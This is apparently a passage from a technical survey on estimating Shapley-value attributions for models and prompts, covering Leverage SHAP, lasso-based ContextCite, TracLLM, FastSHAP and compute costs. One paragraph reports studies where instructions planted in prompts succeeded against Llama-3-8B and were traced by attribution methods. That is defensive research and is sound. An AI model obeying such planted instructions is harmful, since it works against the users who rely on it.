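In a regression, the leverage of a data point is the amount by which the fitted value at that point changes when the point's own value changes by 1. Points with high leverage are hard to replace with others, so sampling in proportion to leverage is a standard way to approximate a large regression from a few of its rows. Computing the leverage of all 2^d masks directly would be far too slow, but Musco and Witter found a simple formula. The leverage of a mask is the product of three terms:

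- its kernel weight, 1/(C(d,s) × s × (d − s)), without the constant factor d − 1
- the squared length of its vector after subtracting the mean s/d from every entry, which is s(d − s)/d
- d, because the full set of masks measures every difference between features equally well

A mask that keeps s of the d sentences has leverage 1/C(d,s). There are C(d,s) masks of size s, so every size has a total leverage of 1. Leverage SHAP therefore draws a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability and then a random mask of that size. With 98 sentences, about 1% of its draws keep a single sentence, compared with 9.8% for KernelSHAP. Leverage SHAP adjusts the regression weights to account for this difference in sampling, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

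The guarantee uses the weighted squared error of the regression over all 2^d masks. The Shapley values minimise this error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores have an error at most 1 + ε times the minimum if the number of evaluations is of order

d log(d/δ) + d/(εδ)

For fixed ε and δ, this is of order d log d, so the number of evaluations per feature grows only as log d. Musco and Witter mention that Tyler Chen and colleagues (2025) have since proved finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

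The scores can be inaccurate even when the increase in regression error is small. The theorem implies that the squared error of the scores, summed over all features, is at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ is the weighted squared size of the remainder r divided by the weighted squared size of the additive part, after removing the equal share that every feature gets. When v is additive, γ is 0 and the scores are exact, but strong interactions between features make γ large and the bound weak.

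Computing γ takes all 2^d evaluations, so Musco and Witter measured it only on their four smallest datasets, which have 4 to 12 features. On each dataset, the median γ was between 0.14 and 0.40, and at least three quarters of the inputs had γ below 1. They also built artificial value functions with different values of γ. The error of the scores rose with γ for every regression method they tested, so γ affects the actual error as well as the proven bound.

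The theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of d log d, so it can't tell a user how many masks to evaluate. One step in the proof leads to a more practical rule. For unpaired masks, with m well above d but far below 2^d, the squared error of the scores relative to their squared size is roughly

γ × d/m

or less, if the scores are similar to one another. With ten masks per feature, this is γ/10. The table compares the rule with the average error of the unpaired version of Leverage SHAP.

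| Dataset | Features | Median γ | γ/10 | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

The rule predicts the error well for Diabetes and Adult. It overestimates the error for California, probably because 80 evaluations cover almost a third of the 256 masks and Leverage SHAP never draws the same mask twice.

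If γ is 0.3 and we want a typical error of 10% of the size of the scores (a relative squared error of 0.01), the rule gives 30 masks per feature, or about 2,900 for 98 sentences. If pairing reduces the squared error by a factor of four, about 740 are enough. Both numbers are far above the 97 masks needed to determine the scores. Just above 97 masks, the error is even larger than the rule predicts. In a regression with normally distributed predictors, d/m becomes roughly d/(m − d), which is 10 when m exceeds d by 10%. Masks aren't normally distributed, but they should behave similarly.

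Musco and Witter compared the methods on tree-based models because a fast algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for them, even with 101 features. The table shows the median relative squared error over 100 runs with ten evaluations per feature. The SHAP library's version of KernelSHAP pairs its masks and avoids some repeated masks.

| Dataset | Features | KernelSHAP, unpaired | SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
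|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 12 | 0.0412 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

Taking square roots, the typical error on Communities was about 30%, 13% and 10% of the size of the scores.

Averaged over all datasets and sample sizes, Leverage SHAP had half the squared error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. Much of this reduction came from the small datasets; on the four datasets with 60 or more features, the average reduction was about 35%. Pairing reduced the error more than the new sampling distribution did. On those four datasets, adding pairs to KernelSHAP reduced the average squared error by a factor of 4.5 to 7, while switching from KernelSHAP's distribution to leverage scores reduced it by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 when both methods used pairs and allowed repeats.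 Permutation sampling, run forwards and in reverse, was about as accurate on these datasets as the SHAP library's KernelSHAP.

The theorem doesn't quite cover the version of Leverage SHAP used in these experiments. The proof assumes that the number of masks of each size is random, whereas the released software fixes it in advance. A version that chose these numbers randomly had nearly the same error, so the mismatch probably makes little difference.

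Musco and Witter also explain why no method can guarantee an estimate of every score to within a constant factor. Suppose v is 0 on every mask except one. The Shapley values are not zero, but a user who never evaluates that one mask sees only zeros. Finding the mask could take nearly 2^d evaluations.

### Weights for repeated masks

Part of the error comes from the random counts of repeated masks. The fixed weight that Olsen and Jullum use instead is the expected count, given that the mask is in the sample. If p is the probability of drawing the mask once and L is the number of draws, this is

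Lp / (1 − (1 − p)^L)

With ten features and 100 draws, the formula gives a weight of 2.3 to a mask that keeps one feature and 1.01 to a mask that keeps five.

Giving each distinct mask its raw kernel weight makes the single-feature mask 70 times as heavy as the five-feature mask, instead of about twice as heavy, because it ignores the masks missing from the sample. Each five-feature mask has only about a 3% chance of being drawn, so the few sampled ones have to represent many others. Olsen and Jullum found that raw kernel weights do poorly unless the sample contains almost every mask.

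The SHAP library first includes all masks of the smallest and largest sizes if the budget allows, then samples the rest in pairs. Olsen and Jullum also found that version 0.46.0 doesn't pair masks that keep exactly half of the features, which exist only when the number of features is even. They couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Their corrected version always samples in pairs.

### Modelling the interactions

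Sampling more masks averages out the noise from interactions. Modeling the interactions also reduces this noise, because it leaves less of v unexplained.

PolySHAP does this by adding interaction terms to the regression. It then divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its members, as the Shapley value does. The scores still converge to the Shapley values as m approaches 2^d, whichever interactions the user includes. But each interaction adds a coefficient, and the number of masks must exceed the number of coefficients. Since pairing already accounts for pairwise interactions, the first useful additions are three-way interactions, and 98 sentences have 152,096 of these.

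Regression MSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits a different kind of model to the sampled evaluations. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can represent interactions without a separate coefficient for each, and a fast algorithm computes their exact Shapley values. If g is the function the trees have learned, the linearity of the Shapley value gives

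φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g)

The first term is exact. Regression MSR estimates the second from the sampled masks with a method that, like the difference in means, uses every evaluation for every feature. Such methods are usually noisy, but here the noise depends on v − g, which is small if the trees fit well. Without the second term, the scores would converge to the Shapley values of the trees, not the model.

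Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues propose OddSHAP, which combines the two ideas. It fits boosted trees to find the most important interactions in the odd part of v, then runs a regression with only those interactions. The researchers compared OddSHAP with other methods at 74 to 110 evaluations per feature. The table gives mean squared errors as multiples of Leverage SHAP's error on the same dataset.

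| Method | DistilBERT (14) | ViT16 (16) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) | Crime (101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| Trees without a correction | 4.7 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Regression MSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 9.4 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Correcting for the remainder was more accurate than using the trees alone in every column. But Regression MSR had nine times the error of Leverage SHAP on the Cancer dataset, so a more flexible model isn't always better. OddSHAP beat Leverage SHAP on all five datasets.

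The advantage was smaller for the two neural networks in the table, DistilBERT (a language model) and ViT16 (an image model), where OddSHAP reduced the error by a factor of 1.7 to 2.7. On the other three datasets the factor was 6 to 11. Those results may overstate the advantage of methods that use trees. With 79 or 101 features, exact Shapley values are usually available only if the model being explained is made of trees, and boosted trees are well suited to imitating such a model. The results on neural networks are a better guide for prompts and neurons, but they cover only 14 and 16 features.

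### What to report

An attribution should be reported with the number of features, the number of distinct masks, and whether the mask count includes complements. "1,000 samples" can mean 1,000 evaluations or 1,000 pairs. Either is enough to determine the scores for 98 sentences, but with 600 features, 1,000 evaluations make only 500 pairs, which are too few.

Each score also needs a standard error, calculated from batches or repeated runs. Suppose two sentences have scores of 0.30 and 0.27, each with a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are roughly independent, the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of about 0.028, so it is too small to show which sentence matters more. With ten batches, the standard errors are uncertain by about a quarter, so close cases like this need more masks.

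Repeating the estimation with a few different random seeds shows how stable the conclusions are. If the user wants the five most important sentences, they can count how many sentences appear in the top five of every run. If v(S) is an average over a small random sample of background rows, each run should also draw new rows. Otherwise every run contains the same sampling error in v, and comparing the runs can't reveal it.

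Agreement between runs does not show that the scores are accurate if every run uses the same masks. The scheme with 2d + 2 evaluations makes no random choices, so every seed gives feature 4 the same score of −0.125 and the standard error is 0. A better check is to evaluate v on some additional random masks and compare the values with the sums of the scores. If the sums are close to the values, v is nearly additive on masks like these and few masks are needed. If they are far off, the scores may still be accurate, but only if m is large enough to average out the interactions.

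## Estimating attributions with fewer evaluations than features

With fewer than d + 1 evaluations, infinitely many sets of scores fit the results. To choose among them, the user has to assume something about the scores. The most common assumption is that only a few features matter. Others are that whole groups of features can be ruled out together, or that similar inputs have similar scores. If the assumption is wrong, the scores can be badly wrong and still fit every evaluation.

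### Sparsity

Suppose v is additive over eight features, numbered in binary from 000 to 111, and only feature 101 has an effect, which is 6. We evaluate three masks. The first keeps the four features with a 1 in the first position, and the other two do the same for the second and third positions. Their values are 6, 0 and 6. If exactly one feature has an effect, it must be 101, so we need five evaluations to find it, counting v(∅) and v(N), instead of nine. For 98 sentences, seven such masks are enough, because seven binary digits can number 128 features.

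The five evaluations alone don't show that only one feature matters, because effects of 6 for feature 100, 6 for feature 001 and −6 for feature 000 would have produced the same values. The minimum-norm solution also fits them, but it gives feature 101 a score of only 3, three irrelevant features 1.5 each, and a fourth irrelevant feature −1.5.

The true scores do differ from these alternatives in one way, which is that their absolute values have the smallest sum. The sum is 6 for the true scores, 9 for the minimum-norm solution and 18 for the other alternative. The lasso, a form of regression with a penalty on absolute values, uses this difference. It chooses a constant b and weights w_i that minimise

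(1/2m) Σ (v(z) − b − zᵀw)² + λ Σ |w_i|

where the first sum runs over the m sampled masks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Raising a weight from 0 to a small number ε adds λε to the penalty, so the weight stays at exactly 0 unless raising it reduces the error faster than that. A penalty on squared weights would add only about ε², which is negligible for small ε, so it would make weights smaller but seldom exactly 0.

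The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain. If v is additive and we have many masks that keep each feature independently with probability 1/2, each weight ends up 4λ closer to 0 than the true effect. With λ = 0.1, an effect of 3 becomes 2.6, and any effect between -0.4 and 0.4 becomes 0. To undo the shrinkage, some software uses the lasso only to select features and then fits an ordinary regression on the selected features.

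### When the lasso needs few masks

If k of the d features matter, the lasso needs on the order of k log(d/k) masks, because the masks have to distinguish between all possible sets of k features and the logarithm of the number of such sets is roughly k log(d/k). Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that gives a slightly larger figure, k log d, for masks that keep each feature independently with probability 1/2.

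These formulas leave out a constant factor. In the Antarctica example, two of the 98 sentences account for most of the response, so k ln(d/k) is about 8. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 masks, about four times that. If the same factor held for larger k, the lasso would need as many masks as ordinary regression once about 11 sentences mattered. This is only a rough guide, since fewer than 32 masks might have been enough.

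The masks also have to vary the features independently. If every mask keeps or removes two sentences together, no regression can separate their effects. Many of KernelSHAP's masks keep or remove nearly every sentence, so they vary the sentences less independently. With 98 sentences, the correlation between keeping one sentence and keeping another is 0.61 under KernelSHAP's sampling and 0 when each sentence is kept or removed by a separate coin flip.

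The lasso gives misleading results when the effects are spread evenly. Suppose each of the 98 sentences adds 1 to v. With 32 masks, the lasso solution has at most 32 nonzero weights, so at least 66 sentences get a score of 0 although all 98 matter equally. The sentences that get nonzero scores depend on the random masks.

Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose v is 1 if at least one of five particular sentences is present and 0 otherwise. Only five of the 98 sentences matter, so the scores are sparse, but v is far from additive. A random mask removes all five with probability 1/32. In a sample of 32 masks, there is a 36% chance that none does, so v is always 1 and the lasso gives every sentence a score of 0. A mask that does remove all five also removes about half of the others. It takes about seven such masks to bring the average number of irrelevant sentences removed by all of them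 below one. Getting seven takes about 224 random masks, more than twice the number of sentences.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses the lasso to attribute a response to sentences in the prompt. For each mask, it deletes each sentence with probability 1/2 and computes the log-odds of the original response given the rest. It then fits a lasso with λ = 0.01 and uses the weights as scores. Since every mask is equally likely, the scores approximate Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values, apart from the lasso's shrinkage. Each forward pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same masks can also be used to attribute any single statement in it.

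To check whether the effects are sparse, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took statements generated by Llama-3-8B and deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by at least a factor of two. Few sentences were relevant, even in long prompts. But this is a leave-one-out test, so it misses redundant sentences and may make the effects look sparser than they are. In a second test without this weakness, the lasso predicted the output on new random masks more accurately than ordinary least squares did when few masks were used for fitting.

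They then compared ContextCite at 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks with leave-one-out and with scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity. As the table shows, there were sometimes at least as many masks as features.

| Dataset | Average sentences per prompt | Most sentences | 32 masks as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 32.4 | 172 | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 36.0 | 95 | 89% |
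| HotpotQA | 42.0 | 94 | 76% |
| TyDi QA | 165.8 | 872 | 19% |

On CNN DailyMail, 32 masks cost about as much as leave-one-out, while on TyDi QA they cost a fifth as much.

One measure was how much a statement's log-probability dropped when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. The other was the rank correlation, across random masks, between the statement's actual probability and the probability predicted by summing the scores of the kept sentences. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all the other methods on both measures, and more masks could improve it further. It also did well on Llama-3-70B.

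Both measures are biased when comparing ContextCite with leave-one-out. When only one sentence is deleted, leave-one-out is the best possible method by definition, because it has already measured the drop from deleting each sentence. The rank correlation favours ContextCite, because the test masks come from the same distribution as the masks it was fitted to. The result on TyDi QA is still good evidence that the lasso can find important sentences with far fewer evaluations than features.

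Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the SHAP library to replace their uniform weights with KernelSHAP's. The sentences this version selected had less effect on the response than those selected with uniform weights, especially when there were few masks. A likely reason is that features are correlated in KernelSHAP's masks.

On DROP, a question-answering dataset, ContextCite's scores for single words predicted the effects of random deletions less well than its sentence scores had, though it still matched or beat the other methods. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement may depend on many words, or that words may interact more strongly than sentences do.

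The method works best when a single passage is responsible. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, each using an instruction planted in the prompt, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. Wang and colleagues ran harder tests, in which any one of five planted texts was generally enough on its own. ContextCite's precision on the long documents was 0.72 to 0.90, far above leave-one-out and somewhat above Shapley values from five random orders. But Wang and colleagues gave it 500 masks for 50 to about 200 features, to match the compute used by their own method. Their results show that the lasso can find redundant texts with enough masks, but they didn't test it with fewer masks than features.

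*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also takes a linear model fitted to random deletions as its starting point, and notes that such a model can predict the effects of deletions well. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that these methods have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern models and can fail when parts of the prompt interact. The theorem behind the lasso doesn't answer this, because it assumes that the effects are sparse and nearly additive. (Liaw and colleagues make a different assumption, that the output responds smoothly to partial removal of tokens.)

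To test the assumption on a particular prompt, Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few masks out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict their values. But with five redundant sentences, v is 1 on 31 of every 32 random masks. Ten test masks will probably all have the same value, in which case scores of 0 will predict them perfectly.

### The ten-feature default in SHAP

The SHAP library uses the lasso even when it has plenty of masks. Since version 0.47.0, its KernelExplainer has kept only ten features by default. According to SHAP's documentation, the estimation is based on a debiased lasso, in which the lasso selects the features and an unpenalised regression then computes their scores. All other features get a score of exactly 0.

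A zero in the output can therefore mean that the model ignores the feature or only that it was not among the ten. Checking the total doesn't distinguish these cases, because the ten scores still have to sum to v(N) − v(∅). Suppose a model adds up 30 columns, each of which contributes 1. The correct scores are all 1, but the default output has 20 zeros and ten scores that average 3.

The previous default, "auto", selected features only when the sample covered less than 20% of all possible masks. With the standard number of evaluations, 2d + 2,048, it skipped this selection for tables of up to 13 columns. The new default selects features regardless of how many masks the sample covers. For a table with 11 columns, 2,070 evaluations are enough to cover all 2,046 masks other than the empty and full ones. The regression could therefore return exact Shapley values, but the new default still gives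 at least one column a score of 0.

The argument l1_reg controls the selection, and setting it to 0 turns selection off. Users can also choose a different number of features, set λ themselves, or use a statistical criterion (AIC or BIC) that balances fit against the number of features. For 98 sentences, the default number of masks makes selection unnecessary, but with only 50 masks, the scores are undetermined without it.

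### Scoring groups of features

Treating several features as one also reduces the number of unknown scores. If the 98 sentences form 14 paragraphs of seven, each mask can keep or remove whole paragraphs, and scoring the paragraphs takes at least 15 evaluations instead of 99. This requires no assumption if the user only wants scores for paragraphs, but it provides no information about the sentences within them.

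The Shapley value of a group isn't always the sum of its members' Shapley values. Suppose v rises from 0 to 1 only when three sentences are all present, and two of them are in the same paragraph. Each sentence has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the two in the same paragraph sum to 2/3. But if whole paragraphs are scored instead, only two paragraphs are involved, so each gets 1/2. The SHAP library can mask features according to a hierarchy of groups, and its documentation calls the resulting scores Owen values.

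To find individual features, we can score large groups first and split only those that seem to matter. Wang and colleagues do this in TracLLM, their method for finding the K most important texts. It divides the context into at most 2K groups, scores them, keeps the K highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats this until every remaining group is a single text.

For example, with 128 passages and K = 4, the search starts with eight groups of 16 passages, keeps four, and splits them into eight groups of 8. After further rounds with groups of 4, 2 and 1, it returns four passages. If we discard rejected groups from the prompt and estimate the group scores from ten random orders, each round takes 71 evaluations, 70 for intermediate masks and one for the current full set. The five rounds and v(∅) take 356 evaluations in total, compared with 1,272 for ten orders of the 128 individual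 passages. With 1,024 passages, the search takes 569 evaluations instead of 10,232, because each doubling of the context adds only one round. If we score the groups with leave-one-out instead, the search over 128 passages takes 45 evaluations, compared with the 129 needed to determine every passage's score.

The search fails when effects within a group cancel. This can easily happen in a real document, for example when one sentence states a dose and the next says that it is out of date. Suppose four passages have additive effects of 5, −5, 1 and 0, and we want the most important one. If we group the first two and the last two, the group scores are 0 and 1, so the search discards the first group and returns the passage with an effect of 1. Grouping the first passage with the third and the second with the fourth would give scores of 6 and −5, and the search would return the first passage. Repeating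 the search with different random groups therefore helps, but the number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of repeats.

Redundancy also affects the search if we score the groups with leave-one-out. When two copies of a fact are in the same group, removing the group removes both, so the group gets a high score. Once a split separates the copies, both new groups score 0. Shapley values avoid this. Wang and colleagues prove that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible text in two cases: when the model gives its output only if all of the texts are present, and when it gives the output if any one of them is. The proof assumes that K is at least the number of responsible texts, and that v is 1 when the model produces the output and 0 otherwise. Adding a text never lowers v in either case, so contributions don't cancel.

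In the paper's experiments with five planted texts, TracLLM's precision on the long documents was 0.94 to 0.98, higher than ContextCite's with similar compute. Scoring each text alone gave nearly the same precision and took about a hundredth of the time on MuSiQue (4 seconds instead of 404). TracLLM combines its Shapley scores with text-alone scores, so these tests don't show how much the grouping contributed to its accuracy.

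### Finding only the top features

Sometimes the user needs to know only which features have the highest scores, not the exact scores. For example, a US lender that rejects a loan application has to give the main reasons, and may need only the four columns that counted most against the applicant. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate problem, where the goal is to find k features whose Shapley values are all at least the true kth-highest value minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

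The simplest approach is to keep sampling until every score's confidence interval is narrower than ε. This wastes evaluations on features whose rank is already clear. Suppose we want the top two of four features, and the estimates so far are as follows.

| Feature | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

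A and B are clearly the top two, since their lower bounds are at least 0.26 and the upper bounds for the others are at most 0.20. But if ε is 0.02, the simple rule still requires narrowing A's interval from a width of 0.20 to 0.02, which takes 100 times as many samples of A.

Kariyappa and colleagues instead stop sampling when the highest upper bound outside the current top k exceeds the lowest lower bound inside it by at most ε. If the estimator can sample features separately, they also direct new samples to the features at this boundary, here B and C. Each KernelSHAP mask contributes to all the scores, so KernelSHAP benefits only from the new stopping rule. Across the most common credit datasets, the methods improved sample efficiency fivefold on average.

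This saving comes after the estimator has a first estimate for every feature. Without further assumptions, finding the top feature takes as many evaluations as scoring all of them. If the rank is below d, we can add any multiple of some nonzero δ to the scores without changing the fit. The entries of δ sum to 0, so at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Adding a large enough multiple of δ puts a feature with a positive entry first, and subtracting one puts a feature with a negative entry first, so the evaluations don't determine the top feature.

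### Training a network to predict the scores

The methods so far explain each input separately. A company that scores thousands of loan applications with the same model could instead use what it learns from one application to explain the next. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network that takes an input and returns all d scores in one forward pass.

Training doesn't require any known Shapley values. At each step, the algorithm draws an input and a mask S from KernelSHAP's distribution, evaluates v(S), and adjusts the network to reduce

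(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈S} predicted score of i)²

This is KernelSHAP's squared error, except that the scores come from a network shared by all inputs. The algorithm can add an equal share of any shortfall to each score so that the scores sum to v(N) − v(∅). With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing the average error gives the exact Shapley values for every input.

A single input can now have fewer masks than features. In their experiments on tabular data, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 masks per input, in complementary pairs, although one dataset had 96 features. Those masks alone wouldn't determine an input's scores. The network also relies on what it learned from other inputs, so its scores are reliable only for inputs that resemble the training data.

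On tables with 12, 60 and 96 features, KernelSHAP without pairing needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per input to become as accurate as FastSHAP. With pairing it needed 250 to 1,000, and permutation sampling with paired orders needed 200 to 500. These estimators keep improving with more evaluations, whereas FastSHAP's error stays the same unless the user trains its network further.

The cost of training can be large. Jethani and colleagues explained 1,000 images from each of two datasets, with 196 image regions as features.

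| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 minutes | 146 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 minutes | 0.04 minutes |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 454 minutes | 1,090 minutes |

FastSHAP therefore takes less total computation than KernelSHAP after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. There were too many features to compute exact Shapley values, so Jethani and colleagues tested the image scores by removing the highest-scoring regions. Removing the regions that FastSHAP scored highest reduced the classifier's accuracy more than removing those that KernelSHAP scored highest, on both datasets. When they instead kept only the highest-scoring regions, a version of KernelSHAP with FastSHAP's value function did better than FastSHAP.

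A new version of the model needs a new explainer, or at least further training of the existing one, because the model's Shapley values may have changed. For a single response to one long prompt, training an explainer would take far more computation than evaluating the d + 1 masks directly.

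## The cost in forward passes

Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course material on attribution for language models, rates removing one token at a time as "very slow" and SHAP as "extremely slow". This ranking fits how people usually run the two methods, but the minimum for both is d + 1 evaluations, which is all that leave-one-out uses and just enough to determine a Shapley estimate. Any difference in compute comes from the extra evaluations a Shapley estimate needs to be accurate and from how much compute each evaluation takes.

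### Evaluations by method

The table includes the evaluations of v(∅) and v(N) where a method needs them, except in the SHAP row, where two more would make no practical difference. Each method's error is relative to the score that method is meant to compute.

| Method | Evaluations | Error | What is learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | None | The effect of removing each feature from the full input |
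| Permutation sampling, one order | d + 1 | None if v is additive, otherwise often large | One marginal contribution per feature |
| KernelSHAP at its minimum | d + 1 | None if v is additive, otherwise often large | The only scores that fit the sampled masks |
| KernelSHAP with pairing, at its minimum | 2d | None if features interact at most in pairs | Scores free of pairwise noise |
| KernelSHAP at the SHAP library's default | 2d + 2,048 | Depends on d and on the interactions | Estimated Shapley values |
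| Exact Shapley values | 2^d | None | Shapley values and every interaction |

Evaluations beyond the first d + 1 are useful only if features interact. By the rule of thumb in the section on accuracy, reaching a typical error of 10% takes about 30 masks per feature without pairing, or perhaps 7 to 8 with it. This is equivalent to 7 to 30 leave-one-out sweeps, regardless of the number of features.

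Exact Shapley values are practical to compute only for small d. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) includes a benchmark on an image model with 16 features, which took 65,536 evaluations per image. Leave-one-out would need 17. The researchers stored all the model outputs so that each estimator they tested could look them up instead of running the model again.

Comparisons between estimators can change when we count evaluations instead of samples. In an experiment with ten features, *Shapley Values* found that paired permutation sampling had much smaller errors than paired KernelSHAP for the same number of samples. But each sample took 20 evaluations for permutation sampling and two for KernelSHAP. After adjusting for this, the paper recommends KernelSHAP when evaluations account for most of the computation.

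The number of evaluations is also easier to adjust with KernelSHAP, because it doesn't have to complete whole orders. This matters when each evaluation takes a lot of compute. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), for example, applies Shapley values to banks' loss forecasts, and each evaluation requires a complete forecast run. The paper recommends computing exact values when there are only a few blocks of inputs.

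### The SHAP library's default

The default in SHAP is 2d + 2,048 evaluations, and cuML, the GPU library from RAPIDS, uses the same formula.

| Features | Leave-one-out | SHAP default | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2,248 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 4,048 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 22,048 | 2.2 |

The default masks come mostly in complementary pairs, and determining the scores takes at least d − 1 pairs. Whatever the value of d, the default leaves only about 1,024 pairs beyond that minimum to average out interactions. With 10,000 features, for example, it gives 11,024 pairs when the minimum is 9,999. The ratio's fall towards 2 therefore doesn't mean that accurate Shapley values need fewer forward passes relative to leave-one-out.

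The squared error is roughly proportional to d divided by the number of equations beyond the minimum. With SHAP's default number of evaluations, and its default selection of ten features turned off, this ratio is about d/1,024, which is 0.1 for 100 features, 1 for 1,000 and 10 for 10,000. Keeping the accuracy of the 100-feature case would require about 22 evaluations per feature at every size, or some 225,000 for 10,000 features. That is about 22 times as many evaluations as leave-one-out needs.

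Users who pay for each call to a language model often use few masks. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affect the answers of five language models. The main experiment used 200 masks for each of 285 questions, which took 57,000 calls per model. Leave-one-out would have taken 28,785. If the 200 masks formed complementary pairs, they gave at most 100 independent equations, one more than the minimum, so the scores for any single question could be very noisy. Averaging over the 285 questions reduces the noise, and the paper claims only enough precision to detect the adjectives with large effects. Two follow-up experiments used 100 masks per question and condition. If they scored all 100 adjectives and used pairs, there were too few masks to determine the scores. The experiments took about 1,425,000 calls in total.

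### Background rows and batching

Averaging over B background rows multiplies the number of forward passes in both methods by about B. If a user supplies no background data, the R package from ModelOriented draws 200 rows from the data to be explained, provided there are at least 50 rows. With 200 background rows and 100 features, leave-one-out takes 20,001 forward passes (v(N) needs only one) and SHAP with its default number of masks takes about 450,000, so the ratio is still 22.

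Memory can become the limit before running time does. The code in Sankaran's notes copies the background data once for every mask before running the model. For 2,248 masks, 200 rows and 100 columns, the copies contain 45 million numbers, or 360 megabytes at eight bytes each. With 4,048 masks and 1,000 columns, they take up 6.5 gigabytes.

Batching, or running several masks through the model together, cuts the waiting time because a GPU often has spare capacity when it processes one short input. The number of arithmetic operations stays the same. Spreading the masks over four GPUs also cuts the waiting time, but it doesn't reduce the total GPU time.

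Leave-one-out, permutation sampling and KernelSHAP can all use batching, because the user can list every mask before running the model. Hierarchical search can batch only within a round, since each round's masks depend on the previous results. Batching also helps less with long prompts, because a single prompt may already keep the GPU busy.

### Shorter inputs

Deleting text reduces the compute needed for an evaluation. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses the standard estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per model parameter for each token, so a mask that keeps half of the tokens needs about half as much compute as the full prompt. The actual saving on a long prompt is somewhat larger, because the estimate omits the part of the attention computation that grows with the square of the length.

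Shorter prompts take less compute, which favours Shapley estimates because their masks keep far fewer passages on average. Suppose a prompt has 100 passages of equal length. Each leave-one-out mask keeps 99 of them, so leave-one-out takes about as much compute as 100 runs of the full prompt. A random order uses masks of every size from 1 to 99, which keep 50 passages on average, so it takes about as much compute as 50 full runs. KernelSHAP's masks also keep half of the passages on average. A paired estimate with 2d evaluations therefore takes about as much compute as leave-one-out with d + 1 evaluations.

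Masking text reduces the compute per forward pass only if the text is deleted from the prompt. Replacing each token with a placeholder leaves the prompt at full length, and overwriting neurons or table columns doesn't shorten the forward pass.

### Stored prefix computations

Most language models process text from left to right. For each token, they compute tensors called keys and values, which later tokens use. Software can store these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it (*Mirage*, 2026), so two prompts can share stored results only up to the first token where they differ.

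Leave-one-out benefits a lot from this because removing passage i leaves the first i − 1 passages unchanged, so the model only has to process what comes after it. With 100 passages, removing the first saves nothing, while removing the last leaves only the question and the response to process. Averaged over all the passages, this saves about half of the computation.

A random mask usually removes a passage near the start of the prompt. If it keeps each passage with probability 1/2, it keeps an average of one passage before the first gap. With 100 passages, the cache of the full prompt then avoids recomputing one of the 50 passages in a typical mask, or 2%. Caching every prefix shared among 1,024 random masks raises the saving to only about 9%. KernelSHAP draws more masks that remove only a few passages, so with 100 passages, the cache of the full prompt saves about 19% of its computation.

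The next table shows how both savings change the compute needed for 2d + 2,048 KernelSHAP masks relative to leave-one-out. Its figures are for passages of equal length and exclude the question and response, which the model has to process every time.

| Features | Ratio of evaluations | Ratio of computation, text deleted | The same, with stored prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
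| 10,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Deletion halves the ratio, and the cache then restores most of the difference.

Some systems reuse stored results even when the preceding text has changed. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) tested this on a simulated workload of prompts with retrieved documents. With 30 gigabytes of cache, the system found 63.9% of the tokens already stored, compared with 3.3% for ordinary prefix caching. Answer quality held up well for single-document questions and summaries, but the method had clear limitations when the model had to reason across documents.

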